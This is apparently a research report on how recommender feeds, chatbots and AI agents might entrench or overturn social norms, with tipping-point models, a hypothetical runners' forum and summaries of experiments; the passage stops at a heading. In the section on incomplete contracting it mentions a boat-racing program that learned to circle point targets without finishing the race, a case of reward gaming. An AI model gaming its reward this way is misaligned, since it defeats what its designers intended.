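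A recommender system's reach could help a community escape a bad norm. If most members privately dislike the norm, thousands of them could learn in a day, from one popular post mocking it, that they aren't alone, whereas opponents of footbinding had to recruit family by family. The same reach could also establish a new bad norm. In the simulation by Centola and colleagues, an unpopular norm spread because agents mistook their own neighbourhood for the whole population. A personalised feed is similar to such a neighbourhood, so its users could make the same mistake.

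Amplified punishment can also backfire. The Association for Psychological Science's *How viral outrage can backfire* describes experiments in which people felt more sympathy for someone who had written an offensive post when it had ten outraged replies than when it had two, even when the researchers described the writer as a white supremacist. People who were asked to write an outraged reply themselves didn't show this effect. A feed that draws many outraged replies to a post might therefore weaken the norm it seems to enforce, and the people replying might not notice.

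The norms a feed reinforces depend on which posts draw engagement, and researchers disagree about which ones do. An often-cited analysis of Twitter found that each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 percent, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. Milli and colleagues mention that attempts to replicate such results have had mixed success. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

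Ranking may also matter less than offline events. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) traced all the major shifts in political hostility on Twitter during 2020 to such events, although the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified them.

### Chatbots and the lock-in hypothesis

A feed selects from what other people have written, and readers can see that different people wrote it, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer in its own words. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this could create a feedback loop. Companies train language models on what people write and prefer, people adopt and repeat some of what they read in the models' answers, and companies train the next models on the result. Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its answers partly reflect their own views. Qiu and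 colleagues expect ideas to become less diverse until a false or harmful belief is very hard to dislodge.

Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 people, all estimating the same quantity, such as the share of a community that supports a rule. In every round, each person gathers a little evidence and combines it with the chatbot's latest estimate, which the chatbot built from everyone's previous estimates. The chatbot gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of λ₂. If λ₂ is 1, people trust the chatbot's estimate as much as their own.

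Nobody allows for the fact that the chatbot's confidence comes partly from them, so they count the same evidence again and again. Each trip around the loop multiplies this borrowed confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If the product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually converges on the true value. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later observations. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the true value. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

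The proof doesn't establish how wrong the group will be, and a tiny permanent error would satisfy it. The condition also may not hold for a chatbot with millions of users, because the weight on each person tends to shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a poll of 5 million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

The beliefs in the model could include beliefs about what other people approve of. If members of a community asked a chatbot what most of them think, and it had learned the answer from what they say in public, the loop could make pluralistic ignorance harder to correct, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

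Researchers ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on a contested question from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarised all the opinions, and the agents updated their own. On all four questions the researchers tried, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. In one case, the opinions began evenly balanced around the middle and finished at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

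The convergence isn't very surprising, since the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority. The drift to an extreme is harder to explain, because averaging balanced opinions should leave a group in the middle. Something in how the model summarises or revises opinions probably pushed the agents towards the extreme. People might not behave like that, and they also come across new evidence.

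### The fall in diversity in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts on the twigs and broad themes near the trunk. To measure diversity, they picked random pairs of concepts and measured the size of the smallest branch containing both. If most pairs share only the trunk, people are writing about very different things. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

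If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes in the data. Other measures mostly agreed, though one bent upwards after the third change. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of diversity showed a decline linked to version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Over the whole year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

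Something other than a feedback loop could explain the bends. Other things may have changed around the same dates, and Qiu and colleagues admit that they aren't certain why diversity dropped. People may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, although the researchers doubt that this accounts for the large differences in moral and political concepts. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer training data. If it refused more requests or gave blander answers, people might raise fewer subjects with it, even if none of their writing had reached its training data.

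The WildChat results concern what people talk to a chatbot about, and people can discuss a narrower range of subjects without holding a narrower range of opinions. For example, two people who both ask about abortion add little to the measured diversity, even if they disagree completely. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of what people believe, and even less direct evidence of what they would punish.

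Qiu and colleagues propose a better test, modeled on the feed experiments, in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. For instance, the extension could change what the chatbot says about how many people support a rule, and the researchers could then see whether users become more willing to break it.

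## How automated enforcement changes the chance of overturning a norm

A community abandons a norm once the share of members breaking it reaches a tipping threshold, the point at which the rest do better by joining them. Software that removes posts or ranks them lower punishes the first people to break a norm and hides their posts from everyone else, and both effects could raise the threshold. None of the tipping experiments described below tests automated enforcement of a norm that people want to abandon, so some arithmetic comes first.

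### A forum that wants to change

Suppose the runners' forum has a norm against admitting that you take walking breaks. Members mock anyone who mentions one, although most of them take breaks and would like to discuss them. The following model of the forum is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers.

Breaking the norm is worth b to a member. If she is the only one to break it, the mockery costs her S. If a share x of the members already break it, only the remaining 1 − x mock her, and the cost falls to S(1 − x). Breaking the norm therefore pays when b > S(1 − x), which puts the tipping threshold at

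x* = 1 − b/S.

With b = 2 and S = 2.5, the threshold is 20 percent. When 10 percent of members mention their walking breaks, each loses 2.25 from the mockery, more than the 2 they gain, and they will probably stop. When 30 percent do so, each loses only 1.75. Others then gain by joining in, which reduces the mockery further, until the norm collapses. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version of this process, in which many people dislike a norm but keep quiet because they expect dissent to bring them too much harm, then switch quickly when they see that harm shrinking.

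Now the moderators install software that has learned from past reactions to remove posts about walking breaks. Losing a post costs its author a fixed amount m, however many members have changed their minds. The threshold becomes

x* = 1 − (b − m)/S.

With a penalty of m = 1, the share of members who have to break the norm first rises from 20 to 60 percent, even though the penalty is only half of what a member gains by breaking the norm and wouldn't deter anyone on its own. With m = 2 or more, the norm holds even without human supporters, because a member whom nobody mocks still gains nothing by breaking it.

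The threshold can rise even if the software doesn't make punishment harsher. Suppose members mock less once software enforces the norm, so that S falls to 1.5 while m is 1. The first person to break the norm faces the same total penalty as before, 2.5. But the threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent, because the software's part of the penalty doesn't shrink as people abandon the norm.

### Why slow updating matters

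An operator could retrain the software as the forum changes. If retraining immediately kept the machine's penalty proportional to the share of members who still follow the norm, the penalty would be m(1 − x) and the threshold would be 1 − b/(S + m), or about 43 percent. That is still more than twice the original 20 percent, but below the 60 percent for a fixed penalty.

Real software learns from past behaviour, so its penalty falls only some time after behaviour changes. Suppose half of the members agree to start posting about walking breaks on the same day. If the software adjusted at once, the combined penalty from mockery and removals would be 1.75 for each of them, and they would still be better off posting. If it had learned from last year's posts, the combined penalty would be 2.25, and each of them would lose 0.25 in every period they continued. If they continue until the operator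 retrains the software on their new behaviour, the software's penalty drops to 0.5 and the norm collapses. If they give up sooner, the next version will learn from a record in which the norm looks nearly as strong as before.

Even retraining without delay does little if the record is long. If the record covers a year, and half of the members have been breaking the norm for only the last two months, the average share of rule-breakers in it is about 8 percent, so retraining lowers the machine's penalty only from 1 to 0.92 and the threshold from 60 to 57 percent. If the software removes every post about walking breaks before anyone can react, retraining may not reduce the penalty at all, as in the example of the sarcastic replies.

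A long memory can delay change even when nobody punishes anyone. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates a network in which each ordinary agent adopts whichever of two behaviours has been more common among its neighbours over a fixed number of time steps, including the current one. If all its neighbours switched at once, an agent that counts 12 steps would take seven to follow. A few committed agents move around the network and always keep to the new behaviour. In many versions of the simulation they eventually convert everyone, but the old behaviour lasts longer in some than in others. Shymanski and colleagues deliberately leave out sanctions, so their result doesn't show how punishment would affect the delay.

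Software that follows a written rule has no such inertia, because the moderators could set it to remove the mockery instead. If members who still enforce the norm then lost 1 each, while the people they mock still lost up to 2.5, breaking the norm would be worth 3 more than enforcing it, and nobody would need to go first. Official rules sometimes change what people think. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites research on American states that legalised same-sex marriage at different times, which found that legalisation itself affected attitudes. But changing the rule depends on the people who control the software wanting to overturn the norm.

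### When machines replace people who would have punished

The same arithmetic applies to a good norm. Suppose the forum also has a norm against secretly advertising products, with b = 2 and S = 2.5 as before. If AI agents that never object replace a tenth of the members who would have objected, S falls to 2.25 and the threshold to 11 percent. If they replace a fifth, S falls to 2 and the threshold to zero, so the first secret advertiser breaks even and a second makes a profit.

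Members may also stop objecting to violations because they leave that to software. In the example where S had fallen to 1.5, the norm looks secure while the software is running. If the operator switches it off, anyone who breaks the norm gains 2 and loses less than that from mockery, so the norm collapses at once. This collapse would be welcome for the norm about walking breaks, but not for the one about advertising.

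Language models don't reliably punish the way people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested them in a public goods game where players could pay to punish each other, as in the Melbourne experiment. Agents running on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) punished high contributors more than low ones. A model with 32 billion parameters tended to punish low contributors instead. Overall, the option to punish slightly reduced contributions. These are small models, and today's leading ones may well do better, but a community that replaced its human enforcers with agents like these could lose a useful norm even though punishment continued.

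How much enforcement a good norm needs depends on the circumstances. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulates communities whose members harvest a shared resource that can run out. When the resource regrew at a moderate rate, stronger punishment generally helped communities last longer, though the relationship wasn't linear.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) tested a milder sanction. In groups of four drawn from a community of 12 language-model agents, each agent could contribute up to 10 units to a pot that grew by 60 percent before being shared equally. The agents then rated each other. Those with poor ratings were less likely to start the next groups, and the community could eventually exclude them. Low contributors got worse ratings, but this only slightly increased what they gave in the next round.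 Letting the groups talk beforehand had a much larger effect. After the researchers deliberately disrupted the communities, the agents' expectations recovered faster than their behaviour. A good norm may therefore be slow to return in practice even after everyone agrees on it again.

### Tipping in groups of people

The sociologist Damon Centola, a co-author of *The Emperor's Dilemma*, later tested tipping on real people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two members earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

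Confederates made up between about 15 and 35 percent of each group. In the five groups where they were below 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to get the new name adopted.

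The experiment had no peer punishment. A player who used the unpopular name lost money only because it didn't match, and her partner lost the same amount. The names were also equally good, so nobody had a reason to defend the old one. Centola and colleagues therefore warn that 25 percent isn't a universal figure. In their theoretical model, which assumes that people choose the name that would have paid best in recent rounds, the critical share grows with the number of rounds they remember. That share stays well below half even with a memory of more than 100 rounds, so long memories alone don't make this kind of convention permanent.

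In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied something closer to a harmful norm. They divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most with 20 members, who met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Everyone initially earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Members then began, one by one, to earn more from green, until nearly all of them would have been better off if the whole society had switched. When two players chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and the player with the less popular colour paid more. The economist Charles Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, suggests reading this penalty as punishment, although the software imposed it automatically.

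The tipping threshold in this game is

0.5 − 0.5 b/p,

where b is the extra benefit of one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. It stays below 50 percent for any harmful norm because people who cling to blue also pay when they meet someone who chose green. Once half of the society has switched, the pressure is equal on both sides. In the forum model only rule-breakers pay, so the threshold can go all the way to 100 percent.

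The table shows how many societies abandoned blue in each condition.

| Condition | Threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low benefit from green | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Low benefit, plus a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Low benefit, plus public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
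| Low benefit, plus a reward for successful early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Low benefit, in societies of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Low benefit, plus instant news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The first two rows give a rough idea of what a machine could do. These two conditions differed in the benefit from choosing green, and a fixed fine for choosing green would affect a player's earnings in the same way as a smaller benefit. By the formula, a fine of about a quarter of the maximum penalty would raise the threshold from 30 to 43 percent, turning a society like the six that all changed into one like the six that never did. People might react differently to a fine from a machine than to a smaller benefit, but Andreoni and colleagues didn't test this.

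The threshold has such a sharp effect because someone has to switch first. People may switch early, at a loss, if they expect this to bring change sooner. A person who thinks her switch will bring change γ rounds sooner is willing to switch once a share 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p of the others have. If that share is zero or less, she will go first. With the values of γ that Andreoni and colleagues estimated from their data, the formula implies that about 55 percent of those who prefer green would go first at a threshold of 30 percent, but only about 1 percent would at 43 percent. In simulations, the chance of change dropped quickly once the threshold passed 35 percent.

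The fourth row raises the most concern about machines that learn from sanctions. Members could have made the switch easy by choosing low penalties, but they raised them over time. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, explains that people who preferred blue set high penalties at first, and that people who wanted green then did the same to avoid a messy transition. Members were particularly likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot of money through mismatches. A machine that learned from these penalties would have enforced blue ever more strictly, although nearly everyone had come to prefer green.

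Societies of ten changed their norm more often than societies of 20 in the same condition, but they took so long that they had the lowest average earnings of all. Enforcement that only slows a change can therefore do harm even if the community eventually makes the change.

In these experiments everyone eventually wanted the same thing. Efferson points out that a tipping point may not exist in a community of groups with opposed identities, such as people who wear face masks and people who take pride in refusing them. An unjust norm that benefits many people can be similarly hard to overturn. If half of the forum's members enjoyed the mockery and would never give it up, the other half could still pass the original threshold of 20 percent, but could never reach the 60 percent that the machine's fixed penalty requires.

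### Tipping among AI agents

Some communities now include AI agents that write, vote or negotiate, which can keep a convention in place just by following it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming experiment with groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last few rounds. Once a group had settled on one of two letters, the researchers added agents that always chose the other.

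The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the language model and on which letter was already in use. Groups that start without a convention tend to settle on one letter more often than the other, even when individual agents show no preference on their first move. That letter was also harder to overturn. In groups running on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the less favored letter gave way without any committed agents.

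No letter of the alphabet is better than another, so merit doesn't explain this. With norms that matter, agents might likewise keep a bad one or drop a good one because of quirks in how the model responds to its recent history. An operator who tested agents one at a time wouldn't notice the problem.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, mapped these differences across eight emotion words and four newer models. They calculated what would happen in very large populations from how individual agents responded to different histories. In a population running on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 percent could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 percent. For another pair of words, one replaced the other spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could bring the old one back.

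Some changes that a committed group could not make directly became possible if it first established a third word and then replaced it. Fewer than 10 percent of routes through one intermediate word reduced the total commitment required, and the intermediate word may itself become entrenched. Flint and colleagues mention a parallel among people, a study in Somalia of whether an intermediate practice could help shift the norm of female genital cutting or would merely become the new norm.

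A harmful norm in a real community would usually involve people as well as machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and language-model agents repeatedly described the same abstract shape to random partners. After each of 40 rounds, they saw their partner's description and how similar it was to their own. The share of agents in a group ranged from zero to 75 percent.

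When agents made up 12.5 percent of a group, the final descriptions were slightly more alike than in all-human groups. With a third or half agents, they were less alike. With 75 percent, they were about as alike as with 12.5 percent, but their content was different. Human-led groups described something like a sitting rabbit, while groups mostly made up of agents listed triangles and squares. In every group with a third or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' original descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's.

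Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents starting with similar descriptions and changing them less than people did. When the researchers told agents to stick to their own wording more firmly, groups agreed less, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. The effect also depended on the model, and agreement returned to roughly the human level when a third of the group ran on a smaller one.

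This experiment started without an established convention, so it shows how agents shape a new one, not how they protect an old one. But agents that rarely change their behavior could also make an existing norm harder to overturn. If half of the forum's members were agents that always followed the norm and mocked anyone who broke it, 40 percent of the human members would have to break it to reach the original threshold of 20 percent of the whole forum.

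These experiments differ most in what happens to someone who breaks the convention.

| Study | Participants | Cost of breaking the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Centola and colleagues | 194 people | Lost money for a mismatch, equal for both partners |
| Andreoni and colleagues | 1,020 people | Penalty for a mismatch, larger for the less popular choice |
| Ashery and colleagues | Groups of 24 or 48 AI agents | Lost points for a mismatch, equal for both partners |
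| Flint and colleagues | Simulated large populations of AI agents | Lost points for a mismatch, equal for both partners |
| Chen and colleagues | People and AI agents together | A low similarity score |

Only the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues included anything like a penalty that fell harder on dissenters, and even there nobody could single out a person to punish. So the low thresholds in the other human experiment, and in some of the AI populations, are probably weak evidence about norms that people or machines actively enforce.

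### What early rule-breakers show everyone else

In the forum model, members know how much they would gain by breaking the norm and how many others already break it. Members of a real community have to find this out, and they learn much of it from the first people to break the norm.

These people show others that the alternative works. Suppose nobody on the forum has ever seen a discussion of walking breaks, so members think it would be worth only 1 to them, when it is really worth 2. They will then wait until 60 percent of the others have broken the norm, rather than 20 percent, before breaking it themselves. A few useful discussions could correct their estimate and bring the threshold back down. But if software removes those discussions immediately, the estimate stays at 1, and a machine penalty of 1 cancels it. The norm would then be permanent, whereas the same penalty in a well-informed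 forum would only raise the threshold to 60 percent.

Chinese families who joined the pledge societies could show their neighbours that daughters with natural feet did find husbands, but the Sudanese women Mackie describes had no proof of this kind.

Early rule-breakers also show members that others are discontented, but this effect depends on how many of the rule-breakers members can see. If software hides half of the posts about walking breaks, 40 percent of the members have to write one before the visible share reaches 20 percent. If it hides more than 80 percent, the visible share never gets that high. This is true even if the people posting never notice and suffer no penalty, so a feed that quietly ranks such posts low could entrench the norm without punishing anybody.

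The experiment by Andreoni and colleagues suggests that news of discontent can make a norm much more likely to change. With the threshold at 43 percent, no society changed on its own, but five of six did after members stated their preferred colour in a poll. Publishing information about the preferences that had developed in other societies led four of six to change. VoxEU gives a combined total of ten, not nine. The poll probably convinced members that the others were now ready to act. It didn't have to correct a false belief about what the others wanted, because members already knew how quickly preferences were shifting.

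Showing people what others did had no such effect. When members saw everyone's choices instantly, only one society in six changed, and in the other five, people made fewer attempts to start a change than they did without that information. They could see that almost everybody was still choosing blue. Early deviation therefore helps when people take it as a sign of wider discontent, but it can discourage them when it seems to come from a few eccentrics. A poll avoids this problem because it lets people state a preference without breaking the norm.

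*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasises that everyone who sees or hears about a sanction learns what the norm is. Readers who see a notice that software has removed a post about walking breaks would be reminded that the subject is forbidden, but they would also learn that someone wanted to discuss it. One notice a month would probably strengthen the norm, whereas hundreds in a week might look like a revolt. If the software removed posts silently, readers would not be reminded of the norm or learn that anyone had challenged it.

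Hiding violations can protect good norms for the same reasons, as it seems to have done in short threads on Facebook. A community is usually better off if its members don't learn from a threat of violence that threats work or that many people would like to make them.

The first people to abandon a norm often suffer for it, even without automated enforcement. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that this happens even when everyone has reasons to want the change. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, people who tolerated risk and disliked conformity were the most likely to switch early. Most of these early switchers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, the original norm, even in societies where the change succeeded.

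## Whether AI should follow the norms people enforce or the norms they endorse

No set of instructions covers every situation, and people fill the gaps with unwritten rules. An AI system therefore can't ignore a community's norms and rely only on what its users tell it, though this may seem safer if automated enforcement can keep an unwanted norm alive. It could learn the unwritten rules from what the community punishes or from what its members privately say they want.

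### Why instructions aren't enough

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system to writing a contract. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Nobody can foresee every such case, and writing them all down would take too long. AI designers have the same problem. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

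Contracts between people work anyway because they come with unwritten terms. Suppose an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects trouble if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Telling the robot never to break anything wouldn't solve the problem, because the boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients. Or those patients might consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

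Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that robots need a human worker's ability to predict what the community would punish, "whatever its content", and should treat a predicted punishment as a loss. A robot built this way could handle situations its designers never imagined, in communities they had never visited, but it would also follow a harmful norm as readily as a useful one.

Hadfield and co-authors go further in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that AI agents should also help punish violators. They imagine an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier, whose deliveries have been late, offers the agent cryptocurrency in return for a new contract. They think democracy depends partly on how ordinary people and firms respond to such requests, because courts and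 police can't deal with them all. If AI agents did business with anyone, a firm that ignored court orders would lose fewer customers and have less reason to obey. The norm against secret advertising in the runners' forum collapsed for a similar reason, when AI agents that never objected replaced a fifth of the members.

Another argument for following the norms people enforce is that nobody has to settle first which values are correct. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. Members of rival parties in a legislature disagree about most things, yet they can pass laws because they follow the same procedures. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to learn what is appropriate in each community and to keep learning from people's approval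 and disapproval. They also doubt that anyone can reliably tell a society's important rules from its silly ones, which is a reason not to let a machine choose among them.

### When people punish out of fear

An AI system built on these principles in nineteenth-century China would have learned that women with unbound feet make bad wives. Leibo and colleagues, who support the approach, acknowledge in their 2024 theory of appropriateness that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that a norm against discussing politics can hide how unpopular an authoritarian government is. In their 2025 paper, they add that a society can function even if many people act as if they agree with its rules only because of coercion, self-interest or habit. They see this as good news because it allows people with incompatible beliefs to live together. But it also means that an AI system may learn a norm from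 people who punish violations of it even though they would like to be rid of it.

One answer is continual learning, in which the AI system keeps updating and so should drop a norm when the community does. This would shorten the delay that comes from training on old posts, but it doesn't help if people's opinions change and their behaviour doesn't. Suppose the share of runners who would like to discuss walking breaks rises from 30 to 90 percent over ten years, but all runners still mock anyone who mentions one because they are afraid of being mocked themselves. A system retrained every night on their behaviour would keep learning the same norm.

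Continual learning could favour the old norm for two practical reasons. Leibo and colleagues point out that giving an AI system feedback takes effort while everyone in the community benefits, so most members will be tempted to leave it to others. The system may then learn mainly from the members who are keenest to punish. Leibo and colleagues also discuss Tay, a chatbot that a group of users deliberately taught to use offensive language. They suggest that a system could learn a new norm right away but apply it only after it passes safety tests. This is a sensible protection against pranksters, but it keeps the old norm in force during testing, even if the new one is better.

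Another answer relies on institutions that can change a rule without causing disorder, as a legislature does when it makes seat belts compulsory. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions", which would bring together citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries to decide how AI agents should behave in a particular field. They would publish standards and worked examples, and would answer agents' questions about unclear cases as they came up. A retailers' association, for instance, could set one up and commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure when they choose suppliers.

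This would help a community that wants to drop a norm but can't coordinate. People may take years to believe that everyone else has heard about a new rule, whereas AI agents could start following it the same day. However, members first have to tell the institution what they really think. In experiments by Willer and colleagues, students who had gone along with the group judged a dissenter more harshly in public than anonymously. A citizens' assembly that debated and voted in the open could therefore confirm a norm that most of its members dislike. A secret ballot would make this much less likely. The institution also needs authority over the norm, which power doesn't guarantee. Families kept binding their daughters' feet despite the Manchu rulers' bans.

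### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher and economist, offers one answer. He thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair-minded and well-informed observer, the "impartial spectator", would see it. In his view, a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, rather than merely avoid being blamed. This distinction seems to solve the problem of fear, because an AI system with such a spectator could recognise that a runner who takes walking breaks has done nothing wrong, however many people mock her.

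The Knight First Amendment Institute essay turns Smith's idea into a measure called "sanction regret". It assumes a classification scheme that labels every action in every situation as permissible or impermissible, and a pattern of behaviour in which people sanction whatever the scheme forbids. An agent's sanction regret is the number of sanctionable actions it takes beyond those that occur in that pattern, with later actions counting for less. An agent that secretly breaks a rule does badly on this measure even if nobody catches it. This captures the half of Smith's distinction in which someone deserves blame but doesn't get it.

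The other half is undeserved blame. Sanction regret can't capture this because it uses the community's own classification of what deserves punishment. An AI shop assistant might work in a town where people punish anyone who serves customers of another race, and where nobody serves them. The assistant's sanction regret would rise every time it served such a customer, so it could get a perfect score only by turning them all away.

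Hadfield and her co-authors would not approve of this. They are writing about democratic societies, which they define as having institutions that reflect the equal worth and dignity of everyone. They also want agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake, so that a person could use an agent to contest a rule. But then the commitment to equal dignity protects the customers, and the spectator adds nothing to that protection.

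But Smith's spectator is also supposed to be well informed, and someone who knew what a community's members privately thought would judge many cases differently. This suggests measuring an agent's behaviour against the norms people endorse, meaning the rules they would support if asked in private and told what others think.

### Where the two policies disagree

The table shows what an AI system would do if it deferred to enforced norms and what it would do if it deferred to endorsed ones.

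| | Most members endorse the norm | Most members don't endorse the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Members enforce it | Example: no threats of violence. Both policies: follow it and help enforce it. | Example: no mention of walking breaks. Enforced norms: follow it and help enforce it. Endorsed norms: don't help enforce it. |
| Members don't enforce it | Example: no secret advertising, when everyone leaves it to others to object. Enforced norms: ignore it. Endorsed norms: follow it, and enforce it if members want that. | Example: a forgotten rule in an old list. Both policies: ignore it. |

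The policies agree about threats and forgotten rules, so the choice between them matters only when the norms people enforce differ from the norms they endorse. It could matter a great deal for the norm about walking breaks. In the forum model, breaking the norm is worth 2 to a member, and the first person to do so loses 2.5 if everyone mocks her. Suppose half of the members are AI agents that don't mention walking breaks themselves but never mock anyone who does. The first person to break the norm then loses only 1.25, which is less than she gains, and the norm collapses without an organised revolt.

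If the same agents stayed silent about secret advertising, the norm against it would collapse too. To weaken one norm and protect the other, the agents have to know which one members want, and they can't learn that from the record of punishments.

An AI system still needs to know which norms people enforce, even if it doesn't support them. Even if most Chinese families had privately disliked footbinding, an adviser who told one family to stop on its own would have put the daughter's marriage at risk. A good adviser would have warned the family and perhaps told them about a pledge society. An AI system could likewise warn its user that a post about walking breaks will attract mockery, then help write the post without joining in.

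The case of secret advertising shows a danger in deferring to endorsed norms. People may sincerely support a rule without wanting a machine to enforce it every time. Most drivers probably support speed limits, but many would object to an automatic fine for driving one mile an hour too fast. A survey would therefore need separate questions about whether people want the rule and what punishment they want for breaking it.

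### What Saudi men privately thought about women working

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) measured the difference between what people in Saudi Arabia endorse and what they believe others endorse, then tested what happens when they learn what others actually endorse. At the time, few Saudi women worked outside the home, and by custom husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives did. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh in October 2017. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and a typical participant knew 15 of the other 29.

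Each man answered an anonymous survey on his own phone, and 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three quarters of them guessed too low.

The researchers showed half of the men, chosen at random, how their group had actually answered. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned them to ask whether their wives had looked for work.

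A second experiment involved about 300 women who had applied to a survey company to make calls from home. The company told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. It then offered all of the women a choice between the job they had applied for and a similar one that paid 20 percent more but involved interviewing people in shopping malls.

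| Outcome | Not told what others thought | Told what others thought |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for a job outside the home | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up for the job outside the home | 15% | 26% |

The rise in sign-ups came entirely from men who had underestimated the others' support. The information probably worked by changing what men thought was acceptable, since most of them already supported women working. Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, so they can't rule out that the information also persuaded some opponents. But the effect was just as large among men who had been in favour from the start.

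About two thirds of the men who received the correction still preferred a $5 gift card. At the time of the follow-up calls, slightly more of their wives had jobs outside the home than did the wives of men who hadn't received it, but the difference could have been due to chance. The follow-up data came from the husbands, and the researchers lost track of about a quarter of them.

Men might also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, even in an anonymous survey. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 men. Some men received a list of political statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Others received the same list plus the statement about women working. By comparing the two groups' average counts, the researchers could estimate the share of men who agreed with the added statement without knowing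 any individual's answer. Their estimate was 80 percent, close to the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly.

The misperception may have lasted for years. In a nationally representative survey from 2010 and 2011, 77 percent of men already supported women working outside the home. Yet in the 2018 national survey, only 4 percent of men had a wife who did. A system that inferred the norm from how many women worked outside the home would probably have missed this support, even if it kept relearning the norm.

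### How to find out what people endorse

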